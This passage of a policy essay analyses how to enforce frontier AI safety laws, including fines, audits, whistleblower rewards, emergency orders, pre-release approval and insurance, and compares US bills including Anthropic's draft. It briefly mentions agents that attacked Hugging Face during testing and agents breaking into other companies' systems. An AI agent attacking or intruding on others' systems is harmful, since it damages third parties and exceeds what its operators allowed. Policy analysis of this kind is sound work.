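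Daily penalties suit refusals to provide information particularly well, since the company can end the penalties by handing it over. In EU antitrust cases, the Commission can charge a company up to 5% of its average daily turnover until it obeys a decision. For the developer in the example, that would be about $4.1 million a day. Microsoft had to pay €860 million in such penalties because it overcharged competitors for technical information that an earlier decision had required it to share.

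Heavy penalties for refusing information requests could encourage officials to ask for everything, and a company might hand over millions of pages that nobody has time to read. A right to challenge a request quickly in court would limit this problem, provided that the company can't use the challenge to stall for a year. Heavy penalties also put pressure on a company to incriminate itself. EU antitrust law deals with this by requiring companies to answer factual questions and produce documents but not to admit an infringement.

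### Independent audits and who pays for them

The FRONTIER Act provides for two kinds of outside review. Every large developer would hire an auditor once a year to check whether it had followed its own framework. "Very large" developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also need a licensed verifier to judge whether the framework and safeguards were good enough. The verifier would report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months.

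In both cases the developer chooses the reviewer. The bill bans financial ties between a developer and its annual auditor, and bans paying the auditor according to the result. But an auditor still has a reason to be lenient if it expects leniency to get it hired again, which was the problem in Gujarat before the reform.

The bill's licensing rules partly make up for this. A verifier can lose its licence if a model it approved turns out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it identified the problem and the developer ignored its advice. The Under Secretary can also order a fresh assessment to check an earlier finding, much like the repeat readings in Gujarat. If the government rarely orders these checks, a careless verifier's mistakes may go unnoticed until after a disaster. Lawsuits wouldn't add much pressure, because the bill protects licensed verifiers from nearly all liability for catastrophes.

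Letting the government assign auditors and pay them from a levy on developers would be a small addition to the bill, which already charges developers a registration fee. But few organisations can do the work, and random assignment achieves little if only three verifiers exist and only one understands the company's systems. Giving auditors access to unreleased models also creates another route for theft. In Roll Call, a critic of an earlier draft objected to its "aggressive auditing regime" and the risk to trade secrets. The bill lets developers restrict copying and note-taking by the annual auditor and require reviewers to work on the developer's premises. These rules are reasonable, but a developer could use them to slow an auditor down.

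### Whistleblower channels

An employee may be the only person who knows that a developer cut a test short. SB 53 protects employees who manage critical safety risks, but it gives less protection to an engineer with a different job who notices the same problem. Under the FRONTIER Act, any member of the public could report a critical safety incident confidentially, but the bill doesn't protect employees from retaliation for reporting. The Under Secretary must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review reports from the public.

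Rewarding whistleblowers may work better than only protecting them. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, 2010) found that employees exposed 41% of the frauds it studied in American healthcare, where informants can claim part of the money the government recovers, and 14% of those in other industries. Healthcare fraud may also be easier for employees to recognise, so rewards don't necessarily explain the whole difference.

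An informant's reward depends on the size of the fine. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10% to 30% of what it collects when sanctions exceed $1 million. A single maximum fine under SB 53 wouldn't meet that threshold. For a $900 million fine, the same percentages would be $90 million to $270 million, enough to compensate even a well-paid researcher for a ruined career. Large fines could therefore improve detection, as they do in cartel enforcement when there is a leniency programme.

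Rewards also carry risks. Employees might delay reporting a small breach until it grows and earns them a larger reward, and safety teams might write less down if any colleague could profit from their notes. A flat reward for early reports would reduce the incentive to delay, but the loss of written records is hard to avoid without a duty to keep them.

### Credit for reporting one's own incidents

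If the authority harshly punishes the incidents that developers report, they may report fewer of them. Suppose a report would reveal a breach of the framework that costs the developer $1 million, and an unreported incident has a 5% chance of being discovered. Not reporting then has a lower expected cost unless the total penalty on discovery exceeds $20 million. If SB 53 added a single $1 million fine for the missing report, the total would be only $2 million. A daily fine of $1 million would bring the total above $20 million in about three weeks.

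The authority could also reduce the penalty for the breach. American pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to the Aviation Safety Reporting System can usually avoid a penalty, unless the violation involved a crime or an accident. Senator Warner's office (2026) has proposed a voluntary reporting system for AI safety incidents, in a bill that would also require testing before deployment.

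Full immunity for self-reported failures would let a developer report the same failure every month and never fix it. Penalty reductions should therefore depend on the developer reporting the failure before the authority finds out, explaining its cause and correcting it. They should be smaller when the failure recurs, and they shouldn't cover deliberate breaches. A developer might still avoid looking for incidents, so it should have a separate duty to monitor for them.

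### From dialogue to orders

Starting with a conversation is sensible when the duty is new and the developer may have misunderstood it. The conversation could continue indefinitely, so each step needs a deadline and a known next step. The AI Office's informal approach lacked these before August 2026.

The FRONTIER Act sets unusually short deadlines. A developer has 14 days to answer a verifier's recommendations, and the verifier then has seven days to judge the answer. The developer must publish a summary of the findings within 30 days of receiving the report. But it faces no specific fine if the verifier finds its answer inadequate. Future regulations could require corrective action, and publicity may help. Otherwise, the bill relies mainly on emergency orders, which require an imminent catastrophic risk. A serious weakness that could become dangerous next year would not meet that threshold.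 A non-emergency power to order particular safeguards, such as monitoring a group of agents that currently has none, would cover such cases.

Emergency orders could suspend a model's development and internal use as well as its release, so they would cover the test environments that the AI Act may not. Defying an order could cost a developer $10 million a day. If the developer in the example earned half its turnover from the suspended model and kept 60 cents of each dollar, it would keep about $25 million a day by continuing to operate the model. Deterrence would therefore have to come mainly from the threat of an injunction and of up to ten years in prison for deliberate violations.

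### Approval before release

Under the current laws, an authority has to discover that a developer skipped a test, but if release requires approval, the developer first has to provide evidence that it ran the test. This makes p very high for the release decision alone, and the main penalty becomes delay instead of a fine.

Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal that would require developers to join a federal evaluation programme and hand over code, training data and weights on request. Developers couldn't deploy a covered model unless they were complying, and a violation would carry a penalty of at least $1 million a day.

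The authority would need enough staff to keep up with releases. If it can test four models at once and takes six weeks over each, it can test about 35 a year. If developers release 40, the queue grows, and officials come under pressure to approve models after less testing. A government could also use its approval power against a company it dislikes for other reasons. Approval at release also comes too late for a model that is dangerous during testing, like the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

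A narrower version would require approval only when a developer's own tests show danger above a set level. That would shorten the queue for approval, but it would give developers a reason to make those tests less sensitive, so outside evaluators would have to repeat some of them.

### Mandatory insurance

The compulsory insurance Trout proposes would give insurers a financial reason to check developers' safeguards. American nuclear power is the closest model. Reactor operators must buy about $500 million of private cover, and if damages from an accident exceed that cover, they all contribute to a shared pool of more than $15 billion. Each operator therefore has a financial reason to care about the others' safety. Unlike fines, a similar pool for AI would give each developer a reason to care whether its competitors skip their tests.

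Insurers, however, set prices from past losses, and no AI catastrophe has happened yet. To reward safer developers with lower premiums, an insurer would need the same access and expertise as an auditor. Coverage of $15 billion would also pay for only 1.5% of a $1 trillion catastrophe. Insurance looks more useful for medium-sized accidents, such as an agent breaking into other companies' systems, which are frequent enough for insurers to learn from. The FRONTIER Act doesn't require any insurance.

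### Keeping technical duties current

If lawmakers write a test into a statute, only another statute can replace it. The FRONTIER Act leaves the details to the Under Secretary, who would issue the minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days and review them every year. Developers and the public could comment on proposed changes.

Under this procedure, the Under Secretary can raise the amount of computing power that makes a model a frontier model, but can't lower it. Training methods keep getting more efficient, so a model that needs 10^26 operations today may later have equally capable successors that need a tenth of that and fall outside the law. A separate bill published by Senator Warner's office (2026) avoids this by defining frontier models by how well they perform dangerous tasks, but a developer may not know before training whether its model will meet that definition.

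Frequent updates force companies to rebuild their processes, and an agency could use an update to impose duties that Congress would have rejected. The agency could make changes on a fixed date each year so that companies can plan for them, and use a faster procedure to update tests that developers have learned to game.

### The bills before Congress

Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act on 24 September 2026. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports that the act would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Department of Commerce that could set enforceable standards and fines of up to $250,000 per violation per day. In October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress.

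| Proposal | Penalty size | Finding violations | Rule content |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Up to $1 million per violation per day; $10 million for defying an emergency order | Annual audits; licensed verifiers for the largest developers | Developers write frameworks that meet the government's minimum requirements |
| Schatz–Warner bill | Up to $250,000 per violation per day | A government board evaluates risks | The board sets enforceable standards |
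| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | At least $1 million per day | Developers hand over code, data and weights on request | No deployment without taking part in the evaluation programme |
| Anthropic's draft | Its June framework proposed fines tied to global revenue | Evaluators certify themselves and report imminent dangers within 72 hours | The government can't set standards for evaluators or safe models |

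The Schatz–Warner fine is a quarter of the size of the FRONTIER Act's, but its board could make up for this by writing clear standards. In the earlier worked example, the clear duty gave the developer four times as much incentive to comply as the vague one. A similar gain here depends on whether the board knows what to require, which it could find out by publishing its standards early and testing them on existing models.

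A government board is also closer to what many campaigners want. In a letter to the Senate in September, a coalition that included Consumer Reports and Common Cause asked for binding government standards and mandatory, independent audits (ARI (2026)). Senate negotiators were meanwhile discussing a broad duty of care, under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Such a duty is vague, but making developers produce the evidence would help because the state can't observe what happens inside the company.

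Anthropic's draft attracted the most criticism. *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) says a model could be blocked only if it posed an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, and only after the Commerce Department had persuaded a federal court. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) reports an objection from Nathan Calvin of the campaign group Encode that the draft tells the court to weigh the harm of blocking a model but not the harm of leaving it available. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, expects self-certified evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits, a concern that the Gujarat evidence gives good reason to take seriously.

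Hashim credits the draft with better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, containment failures and automated AI research. The draft's requirement for a court order also addresses a real concern. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer could challenge a provisional order before the Commerce Department, which would have to justify the order, but ordinary court review would come only after a final order. A provisional order can last 45 days, during which the developer in the example could lose about $1.1 billion at $25 million a day. Letting a judge review the order within a week would reduce that risk without making the government wait for permission in an emergency.

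The draft's lack of any way to update its standards is harder to defend. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it argued itself that regulators should be able to update rules as the technology develops. Anthony Cimino, its head of federal affairs, said the draft didn't include everything the company wanted to see in law (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). He also promised to revise the wording on state laws.

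A federal act could remove enforcement that already exists under state law. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Representative Trahan's office lists SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law as examples of statutes the FRONTIER Act would override. The Act would leave general laws in place, so California could probably still bring a case like the one against OpenAI. Anthropic's draft goes further. Hashim reports that it would stop state courts from suspending a model on grounds of catastrophic risk.

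### The case against stricter enforcement

Compliance has fixed costs, which weigh more heavily on smaller companies. There is some evidence of this from data protection. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Rebecca Janssen and colleagues estimated that the GDPR drove about a third of the apps out of Google's app store and roughly halved the rate at which new ones appeared. That loss was large, although some of those apps may have depended on practices that the law was meant to stop.

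Frontier AI laws reach far fewer companies, and none of them is small in the ordinary sense, since training a model with 10^26 operations can cost around $100 million. The FRONTIER Act also reserves its most expensive duties for larger developers. But every frontier developer must report incidents and publish a report on each new model, and the daily fine has the same $1 million maximum for a company with little revenue as for Google. A cap based on the company's resources would fix this without weakening these duties.

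Vague duties with large fines can also make companies too careful. In medicine, Daniel Kessler and Mark McClellan found in *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine?* (1996) that hospital spending on elderly heart patients fell by 5% to 9% in American states that limited malpractice liability, without substantially worse outcomes. Some of the earlier treatment had apparently protected doctors more than patients. A developer might similarly hold back a useful medical model for months to avoid a small legal risk. The people who would have benefited may never find out, so the regulator hears fewer complaints about excessive caution than about accidents. The risk of excessive caution is a strong argument against attaching very large fines to a duty like "adequate mitigation", but only a weak argument against fining a developer that hides an incident.

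Rules that differ between jurisdictions also add costs. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain in Senator Cantwell’s Frontier AI Framework* (Londono, 2026) argues for a single federal law because a patchwork of state rules is costly and confusing. Much of the saving from a single law would come from common forms and deadlines, and several authorities could still enforce the same duty. The FRONTIER Act would let state attorneys general do so, which would help if the federal government lost interest in enforcement.

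Companies also threaten to leave. Moving the head office would do little to avoid the rules, because the AI Act applies to any model on the EU market and the FRONTIER Act to any developer operating in American commerce. Companies more often withhold a product, as Meta did in 2024 when it kept some of its multimodal models out of the EU, blaming uncertainty about European rules. A developer could also run its riskiest experiments in a country with weaker laws and sell the finished model everywhere, which would let it avoid rules on internal testing unless those rules also covered its work abroad.

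Strict enforcement could also push users towards models that no local regulator can reach. If an American developer has to delay a release by two months, some of its customers may download a Chinese model with published weights and remove its safeguards. This risk is greatest when the two models are about equally capable. If the American model is well ahead, customers who switch have to accept a less capable model, and that model may not yet have the most dangerous capabilities.
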